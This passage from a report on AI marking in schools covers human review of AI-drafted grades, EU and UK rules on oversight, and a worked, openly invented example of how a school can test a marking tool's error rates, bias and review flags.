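Another option is to show teachers the tool's track record. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* recommends simple summaries of a system's expected performance, because most people can't interpret technical benchmark scores. A summary is most useful when it gives separate figures for each type of task. Suppose a tool marks 95 of 100 factual answers correctly and 55 of 100 longer ones, while a teacher marks 70 of each correctly. A teacher who knows only the tool's overall accuracy, 75%, should accept all its marks,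 which gives 150 correct marks out of 200. A teacher who knows both figures can accept the tool's marks for the factual answers and mark the longer ones without it, which gives 165.

Even from the separate figures, teachers can't tell which of the longer answers the tool got wrong. They may also not act on the figures, just as some of the teaching assistants in Leuven did not act on the quality report they saw. It is still unknown how teachers would mark if they had such figures.

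### Holding back AI grades until a teacher has seen them

A tool can also block its grades and comments from reaching students until a teacher has reviewed them. Swanson (2026) describes making this change in *I Built an AI Grading Tool*. Swanson, an engineering teacher, built the tool after falling behind on about 450 assignments in 2024. It could originally send grades and comments straight to students. One student happily mentioned an encouraging comment that had led him to redo his work, but Swanson had neither written nor seen it.

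In April 2026, Swanson stopped the tool from returning grades automatically. The tool now drafts every grade and comment, and Swanson can edit, override, reject or return each one from a single screen. The comment that prompted the change was accurate, but Swanson, who says software can propose a judgment but cannot "own" one, objected that the student had received a teacher's judgment when no teacher had made one.

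The new routine makes a teacher responsible for every grade, but it doesn't necessarily make the grades more accurate. The AI's draft is already on the screen when the review begins, and this order made the Chinese trainees more susceptible to misleading advice. Swanson insists that teachers must check the work against the rubric when they review. A teacher who built the tool and cares about this may well do so, but another could use the same screen to approve thirty grades in a minute.

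Students provide a second check. The tool sometimes deducted points because a screenshot had cut off part of the work or the writing was too faint, and the affected students asked Swanson to look again. Swanson finds that students challenge the AI more readily than they would challenge a teacher. This is an advantage of telling them that AI drafted the grade, but it mostly helps correct marks that are too low.

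### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act treats several uses of AI in education as high-risk, including deciding admissions, evaluating what students have learned and detecting cheating during tests. This would normally cover a program that marks exams but not one that drafts worksheets. Suppliers of high-risk systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stay aware of what the Act calls "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

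A school or university that uses such a system must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending EU regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to the law firm Cooley. The new date for high-risk uses in fields such as education is 2 December 2027, according to another law firm, Garrigues. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the human-oversight duties themselves have not changed.

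Organisations that use or supply AI already have a duty to support their staff's AI literacy, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026). They must take measures but don't have to show that the measures work, so a school could perhaps meet the duty with a text like the one in Estonia.

The UK Department for Education has product safety standards for generative AI in schools, which it updated in January 2026. They mainly cover what suppliers should build and test, such as filters for harmful content, security and the protection of pupils' data. The 2026 version also covers effects on pupils' thinking and emotional development. A product could meet such standards and still mark essays badly, so compliance isn't evidence that its scores are right.

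### Whether a duty of review achieves its aim

Requiring human review protects students from wrong marks only if the reviewer notices them. The Greek teachers left about half of the error in place on average, even in an easy exercise. Review can also introduce mistakes, as when the Singapore teachers changed correct marks.

Stronger incentives may not be enough to correct misplaced trust in AI. The Next Web describes an experiment with an AI that was usually wrong. Paying participants for accuracy raised their share of right answers from 9% to 16%, but people without AI got 27% right. Teachers may do better than these participants because they care about their pupils and know their subject, but they also have less time for each decision. Spending one minute on each of Swanson's 450 assignments would take seven and a half hours, while spending ten seconds on each would take an hour and a quarter.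 Either review would satisfy a rule that requires only a teacher's approval.

Review is more clearly useful for responsibility and appeals, because a student who disputes a mark can go to a person who is accountable for it and can change it. One of Swanson's administrators suggested that the teacher re-mark disputed work by hand. If the teacher does this without looking at the AI's draft, the student gets an independent judgment, which rechecking the draft might not provide.

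The AI Act's requirement that overseers be competent could do more to improve accuracy, depending on how schools and regulators interpret it. If they accept a certificate of attendance as proof of competence, the requirement will add little to the training teachers already get. A more useful standard would require overseers to show that they can catch a tool's mistakes without overturning its correct marks.

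## How a school can test a tool and decide how far to rely on it

Published accuracy figures are a poor guide to how a tool will mark a particular school's work, because accuracy varies with the subject, the type of question and the version of the model. A school can learn more by testing the tool on its own pupils' scripts. Hillside, an invented school, is considering using AI to mark 1,000 end-of-year history scripts, each out of 20 with a pass mark of 10. Its results are also invented, but the arithmetic applies to real schools.

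Testing organisations have done this kind of checking for years. In *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012), Williamson, Xi and Breyer described the evidence they would want before a program helps to score an important test. They asked whether the program suits the test's purpose, whether its scores agree with human scores and with independent measures, whether the results hold across different tasks, and how the scores affect different groups. A school can do most of these checks on a smaller scale.

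### Deciding what counts as a serious error

Hillside's teachers start by writing down exactly what the tool will do, which is to mark typed answers to this year's history paper using the department's mark scheme. They define a serious error as a mark at least 4 away from the one the department would agree on. They settle this before seeing any results, so they aren't tempted to choose a definition that makes the tool look good or bad.

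They could also use the testing industry's thresholds. *Establishing Standards of Best Practice in Automated Scoring* (Wood, Yao and colleagues, 2021) lists several, including three from Williamson and colleagues. A tool's kappa with human markers should be at least 0.70 and no more than 0.10 below the kappa between two human markers. Its average score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average. These checks are useful, but a tool can pass all three and still give a few pupils absurd marks, so Hillside also counts serious errors. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), a guide to scoring answers that test-takers write or speak, advises against a single threshold for every test, because the right one depends partly on how people will use the scores.

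### Marking a sample without the AI

Hillside picks 60 of the 1,000 scripts at random, and three teachers share the marking. They don't see the AI's marks, because teachers who see a wrong mark may correct only part of the error, as many did in the Greek experiment. That would make the tool look more accurate than it is.

One teacher can run such a test, as AlGhamdi did for AI marking of his own computer graphics exam. Before he knew which students would take part, he decided to compare marks on every third script. He covered the students' names and marked 35 scripts within 48 hours to keep his standard from drifting. He finished before looking at any of the AI's marks.

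At Hillside, a second teacher also marks 20 of the 60 scripts without seeing the first teacher's marks, to show how far teachers' marks differ. One of ETS's case studies shows why this matters. The program's kappa with human markers was 0.50 on one question and 0.60 on another, both below the usual 0.70. But the kappa between two human markers was 0.85 on the first question and only 0.55 on the second. The program was therefore much worse than a second human marker on the first question and about as good on the second.

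When the AI and a teacher differ by 4 marks or more, the teacher may be the one who is wrong. Hillside's head of history marks these scripts again without knowing which mark came from the AI. AlGhamdi's results suggest that this step is worthwhile. In his comparison of 20 scripts, 116 of 440 item scores differed by at least half a mark, and some of the mistakes were his own. A school should keep both the original and the corrected marks.

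A random sample of honest work won't show how the tool handles answers meant to trick it. ETS warns that ordinary scoring programs may not recognise unusual answers, so Hillside's teachers also write a few such answers themselves, including a list of keywords, a copy of the question and a fluent essay on the wrong topic. The keyword list alone would have exposed the flaw in Edgenuity's marking.

### What 60 scripts can show

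The AI makes 3 serious errors in Hillside's 60 scripts, a rate of 5%. With so few errors, this estimate is imprecise. The Wilson interval, a standard formula, gives a 95% range of about 2% to 14% for the true rate. Across all 1,000 scripts, the best estimate is therefore 50 serious errors, with a range of about 20 to 140.

Finding no errors would be encouraging but would not prove that the tool is safe. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of seeing none in 60 scripts would be 0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times, which is about 4.6%. A clean sample of 60 therefore still allows a rate of about 5%. A handy approximation for any clean sample is 3 divided by the number of scripts:

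| Scripts checked, with no serious errors | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | about 14% |
| 60 | about 5% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

Marking more scripts narrows the range, but slowly. If Hillside marked 240 scripts and found 12 serious errors, the rate would still be 5% and the range would shrink to about 3% to 9%. At six minutes a script, that would take 24 hours instead of six. The extra work is worthwhile only if it could change Hillside's decision. If the school would accept a rate of 2% but reject one of 14%, 60 scripts are too few. If it would reject the tool even at 2%, it has no reason to mark more.

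If the teachers revise the prompt after seeing the three errors, they would need to test it on a new sample, because a prompt revised to fix those errors will do well on the scripts that contained them. For the same reason, ETS recommends using separate samples to build and evaluate a scoring program.

### Average bias and groups of pupils

On average, the AI gives Hillside's scripts 0.4 marks more than the teachers do. The teachers' marks have a standard deviation of 4, so the bias is 0.1 standard deviations, within the 0.15 limit. AlGhamdi's exam would have failed this check, because the AI's bias was about a quarter of a standard deviation. Hillside also compares the spread of the two sets of marks, since AI marks often bunch in the middle. Wood and colleagues list a guideline that the standard deviation of human marks should be between two-thirds and one and a half times that of the program's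 marks.

An acceptable average error rate can hide a higher rate for one group. Suppose 100 of Hillside's 1,000 pupils are still learning English. A random sample of 60 scripts will include about six of theirs, and even if the AI makes no serious errors on those six, its error rate for the group could be as high as 39%. ETS suggests taking extra scripts from small groups, so Hillside marks 54 more from these pupils. Their scripts then make up more than half of those marked, but the pupils are only a tenth of the year group, so the school has to calculate their error rate separately and give it a weight of one tenth in the overall figure.

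Even with 60 scripts from each group, Hillside could detect only large differences in the rate of serious errors. It would need about 430 scripts from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 5% and 10%, but it has only 100 pupils who are learning English. Average bias is easier to measure because every script provides information about it, not just the few with serious errors. If the gap between the AI's mark and the teacher's typically varies by about 1.5 marks, 60 scripts from each group would be enough to estimate the difference in bias to within about half a mark. With only six scripts from the smaller group, the margin would be about 1.3 marks.

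The fairest way to check a tool for bias is to compare its marks for pupils from different groups whose teachers gave them similar marks. Otherwise, a tool that marks all strong essays harshly will seem biased against any group with many strong writers, as may have happened with GPT-4o and Asian American students.

A school that finds a gap between groups also has to judge its cause. In ETS's case study, the staff accepted a gap of 0.12 standard deviations for one small group after they reviewed the question and found no real fairness problem. They decided not to count another question, where the gap was 0.145, because the group affected was larger, the effect on its scores was substantial, the wording may have been at fault, and the program had marked the question badly overall.

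### Choosing which scripts to review

If the true rate is 5%, the AI will make 50 serious errors in the 1,000 scripts. Suppose Hillside's teachers catch half of the errors in the scripts they check. Checking every script would leave 25 errors. If the tool flags 200 scripts as uncertain and these contain 40 of the errors, checking only the flagged scripts would catch 20 and leave 30. The school would check four-fifths fewer scripts and miss only five more errors.

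Reviewers also make mistakes of their own. The table assumes that they turn 2% of the acceptable marks they check into serious errors.

| What teachers check | AI's serious errors left | Errors teachers add | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| All 1,000 scripts | 25 | 19 | 44 |
| The 200 flagged scripts | 30 | 3 | 33 |
| The 200 flagged scripts, more carefully (80% of errors caught) | 18 | 3 | 21 |
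| 200 scripts chosen at random | 45 | 4 | 49 |

On these assumptions, checking every script is worse than checking only the flagged ones, because teachers could wrongly change any of 950 acceptable marks instead of 160. The advantage of checking only flagged scripts would grow if teachers spent some of the time saved reading those scripts more carefully. The 2% figure is a guess. The Singapore maths teachers changed a larger share of right marks, but their questions were worth only one to four marks.

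The result depends heavily on how well the flags track errors. If flags were no better than chance, the 200 scripts would contain only 10 errors, as in the last row. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), which is not about marking, shows how much methods can differ. Each method was set so that the answers it accepted automatically would be 95% accurate. Overall, 19% of the answers were wrong. The best method sent 38% of the answers to people, and 43% of those were wrong, so people reviewed more than four-fifths of all the errors. A weaker method sent people about twice as many answers (77%), and only 24% of those were wrong.

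Uma and colleagues cite earlier research on marking in which 22% of wrong scores came with high confidence, close to Hillside's figure of 10 unflagged errors in 50. AlGhamdi describes a study of GPT-5 marking a calculus exam at ETH Zürich, a Swiss university. Strict confidence limits greatly improved its agreement with human markers but left people to mark about 70% of the items. Hillside's assumption that 20% of the scripts contain 80% of the errors may therefore be optimistic.

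The school also has to choose the level of confidence below which the tool flags a script. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) found that models' confidence scores cluster near the top of the scale, so a rule such as "check anything below 50%" might flag almost nothing. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) describes a better approach, in which Funayama and colleagues used already marked answers to find a cut-off that kept errors within a chosen limit. The school then needs to test the cut-off on new answers. In the study of automated answers, one method set for 97% accuracy reached only 94.2% on new cases, so it made nearly twice as many errors as intended.

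Hillside's 60 scripts contained only three serious errors, which is too few to show how good the flags are. If the tool flagged two of the three, the true share of serious errors it flags could be anywhere from about 21% to 94%. The school should therefore also check a random sample of unflagged scripts. If the flags were useless, about 5% of the unflagged scripts would contain serious errors, and a sample of 60 would probably include at least one such script.

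*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that the order of review should depend on how likely a mistake is, how much it would matter and how much work it takes to check. Hillside might check a script with an AI mark of 10 before one with a mark of 18, since a small error could change whether the first pupil passes. But a rule that prioritises marks near a grade boundary can easily flag most of the scripts. AlGhamdi's system flagged any total within two marks of a boundary. The boundaries were at 10, 14 and 17 and most students scored between 10 and 15, so it flagged 46 of the 60 scripts.

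### Testing the reviewers

Hillside has assumed that its reviewers catch half of the errors, and it can test this by planting errors. Testing organisations check their human markers in a similar way. They mix scripts that experts have already scored into the ordinary pile and see whether each marker gives the right score. These made up about one script in 20 in one of ETS's two case studies and about one in 10 in the other.

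Hillside takes 40 scripts with agreed marks from its accuracy test, adds them to the 200 flagged scripts, and gives them to teachers who have not seen them before. Twenty of the 40 carry a planted wrong mark and the rest carry the right one. The planted errors should resemble the tool's real ones and include marks that are too generous as well as too harsh. Reviewers know that the pile contains planted errors but not which scripts have them, and someone keeps a list so that no planted mark reaches a pupil.

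The 20 right marks are as important as the wrong ones, because a reviewer who changed every mark would catch every planted error. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes similar measures for people who check a machine's reading of financial documents, including the share of machine errors they accept, the share of correct outputs they change and the time they take.

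If the reviewers catch 10 of the 20 planted errors, their estimated catch rate is 50%, with a range of about 30% to 70%. Checking the flagged scripts would then leave about 30 serious errors, with a range of 22 to 38. If the catch rate is low, Hillside could give reviewers fewer scripts at a time or have them mark the flagged scripts without seeing the AI's mark. It could then plant new errors to find out whether the change helped. Uma and colleagues recommend regular exercises in which teachers look for AI marking errors. They compare these exercises to pilots' training for autopilot failures.

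### Matching reliance to the stakes

The same error rate may be acceptable for practice and unacceptable for a final grade. Hillside might use the tool like this:

| Use of the mark | What the AI does | What teachers do |
|---|---|---|
| Practice feedback | Sends comments straight to pupils | Read a small random sample |
| Homework marks | Marks all the work | Check flagged work and a random sample of the rest |
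| End-of-year marks | Marks all the scripts | Check flagged scripts, marks near the pass mark and a random sample |
| Final grades for a qualification | Acts as a second marker | Mark every script first, and a colleague re-marks any large disagreement |

The last arrangement resembles one that ETS describes, in which an automated score is used to check a human one, and the work gets another human mark if the two differ widely. It saves little marking time but can catch teachers' mistakes as well as the AI's.

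A school may also be able to trust one kind of result more than another. AlGhamdi describes a 2024 study in which GPT-4 graded 252 thermodynamics exams at ETH Zürich. About 95% of the students it passed deserved to pass, but it passed only about half of the students who deserved to pass. A school with results like these could accept most of the AI's passes and have teachers re-mark every fail.

Testing can also show that a school should rely on a tool more. Suppose Hillside's maths department tests another tool on 300 short answers and finds no serious errors, while its teachers' own marks are seriously wrong on 12 of the same answers. The tool's rate of serious errors is then probably below 1%, and the teachers' probably between about 2% and 7%. Having teachers re-mark everything would take many hours and probably make the marks worse. The department should keep the tool's marks and check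 only a small sample.

Uma and colleagues found that, on four-mark maths questions, the AI's mark was more than one mark away from the verified mark on about 1% of answers, compared with 10% for teachers doing their normal work. The teachers also gave at least one mark to 60% of the answers that deserved none. A school with similar questions and equally detailed marking rules could get less accurate marks by insisting that teachers mark everything themselves.

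### Testing again after a change

The test results apply to one model, one prompt and one kind of work. Hillside keeps its 60 scripts and their agreed marks to run through the tool again after any change to the model or prompt. This takes almost no teacher time, and since the scripts are the same, any shift in the average mark must come from the tool. If the average rises by a full mark, the school can stop using the tool until it knows why. The school needs new scripts for a different subject or question type, because the old ones don't test the tool on that work.

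Uma and colleagues warn that providers can update a model without changing its name, so a school may not know when the model has changed. AlGhamdi dealt with this by fixing the model version and turning off automatic updates, but a school that buys a finished product may not have those settings. It can ask the supplier to announce changes, and it can rerun its scripts every term in case a change goes unannounced.

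New pupils may also write differently from earlier ones, so Hillside needs people to mark some new scripts each year. In one of ETS's case studies, two people marked a random 5% of responses, and staff compared their agreement each month with the previous two years' results. For Hillside, 5% would be 50 scripts a year.

### What one school cannot test alone

A single school can't measure very rare errors. To show that a tool makes a serious mistake on fewer than one script in 1,000, the school would need to check about 3,000 scripts and find no serious mistakes. It would have the same problem measuring errors for small groups of pupils. It would also struggle to test the tool's flags, because a sample with few errors gives little evidence about which errors the flags miss. Even the professional standards for educational testing, which Wood and colleagues quote, call for evidence on the reliability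 of local marking only "when adequate-size samples are available".

Schools can solve part of this by working together. If 50 schools each marked 60 scripts using the same questions, mark scheme and version of the tool, they would have 3,000 between them. They could also swap scripts to help find errors that a school's teachers share with the tool. If all of Hillside's history teachers give too much credit for long answers, they won't notice a tool doing the same, however many scripts they mark, but teachers from another school might.

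Hillside also can't tell from testing the tool's marking whether pupils learn more when AI marks their work. Finding out would take a trial with many classes, some of them without the tool. A supplier that sells to hundreds of schools can much more easily organise such a trial and publish error rates for each subject and group of pupils, so a school can reasonably ask for both before it buys.
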